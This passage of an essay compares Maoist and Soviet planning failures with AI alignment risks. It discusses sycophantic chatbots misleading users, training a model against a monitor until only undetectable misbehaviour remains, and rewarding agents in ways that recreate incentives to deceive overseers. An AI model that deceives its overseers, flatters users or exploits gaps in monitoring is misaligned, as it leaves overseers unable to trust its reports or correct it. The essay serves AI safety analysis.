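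The Chinese government as a whole was still disorganized in the ordinary sense. It demanded more grain while moving millions of people out of farming. One commenter on the critical post suggests distinguishing "relative coherence", how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could, from "absolute coherence", the ability to combine many things towards one task. Mao's government had little relative coherence and wasted effort everywhere, but it had enough absolute coherence to take all the grain from a county's barns.

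### Overseers with false beliefs

Beijing can also be compared to the people who supervise an AI system, and the village official to the AI. The official may know more about the harvest than anyone above him, so his supervisors may approve plans they would reject if they knew the facts. Sycophantic chatbots can mislead their users in this way. OpenAI's staff also lacked the facts in July 2026, when, Forlini reports, they did not know of the breach at Hugging Face until about a week afterwards.

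Better monitoring helps, but developers can undermine it by training against it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 ways and a monitor detects 90 of them. If the developers train the model until the alarms stop, they may remove those 90 and leave the ten that the monitor cannot detect. The lack of alarms would then look like success. Worse, some of the 90 may survive in a form that the monitor misses. The "socialist education" of 1957 probably dealt with villagers' complaints of grain shortage in this way.

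OpenAI could investigate, publish its findings and let outsiders examine the records within weeks, so the effects of a week's ignorance have not so far been comparable to those of China's. But AI agents act much faster than county officials, so a delay that would hardly matter in farming may matter a great deal in software.

### Would a capable AI keep its own beliefs accurate?

The argument about imperfect targets usually assumes that a very capable system would understand the world well, but maximizing doesn't guarantee this. In Grace's definition, a maximizer chooses what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs could be as false as Lysenko's.

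There are still good reasons to expect accurate beliefs. A false belief usually makes any target harder to reach, so a system that pursues results has a reason to correct it. Some commenters on Sohl-Dickstein's post argue that developers select for general competence, and that muddled systems will lose to better ones in training and in the market. One adds that AI systems should be easier to improve than brains because people design them, and that a capable system could make itself more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein also allows for this possibility and suggests watching for it as a warning sign.

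But training and competition correct only the errors that show up in the results. If a false belief lowers a system's success rate on a task from 55 to 50 per cent, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 attempts, half with the belief and half without it. A model that writes short programs can make that many attempts in an afternoon. A planner with 100 fields and one harvest a year needs 16 years, during which the weather, the seed and the officials in charge will also change.

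In the discussion of the essay *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a co-author says that fanatical regimes can maintain or even advance their technology while their wisdom and reason decline. Soviet physics, which had to produce a working bomb, and Soviet agronomy, which faced no such test, fit this pattern. An AI might likewise be excellent at programming and persuasion, where it gets quick feedback, but badly wrong about how an economy or a society would respond to a drastic change.

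An AI system would not share all of Stalin's weaknesses. It need not fear humiliation, and one copy has no obvious reason to lie to another as officials lied to Mao. But developers could recreate the incentive to lie if they rewarded some agents for reports that other agents approved of. A system that deceived its overseers might also keep accurate beliefs, as Xue Muqiao advised China's provincial statisticians to do.

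Even an AI with many false beliefs could do great harm. One commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's post points out that people kill millions of amoebas with bleach, although an amoeba behaves more consistently than a person does. A large enough advantage in power makes up for a lot of confusion. Soviet and Chinese peasants died under governments that were wrong about how to grow wheat and rice but knew how to search barns for grain.

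Sohl-Dickstein finds it reassuring that people would notice an incoherent system's failures early, because such a system makes mistakes at every stage of its development. Villagers in several Chinese provinces could see that the Great Leap Forward was failing by the spring of 1959. The government continued the campaign for another year and a half, because noticing a failure does little good when the people who notice it cannot stop the system.
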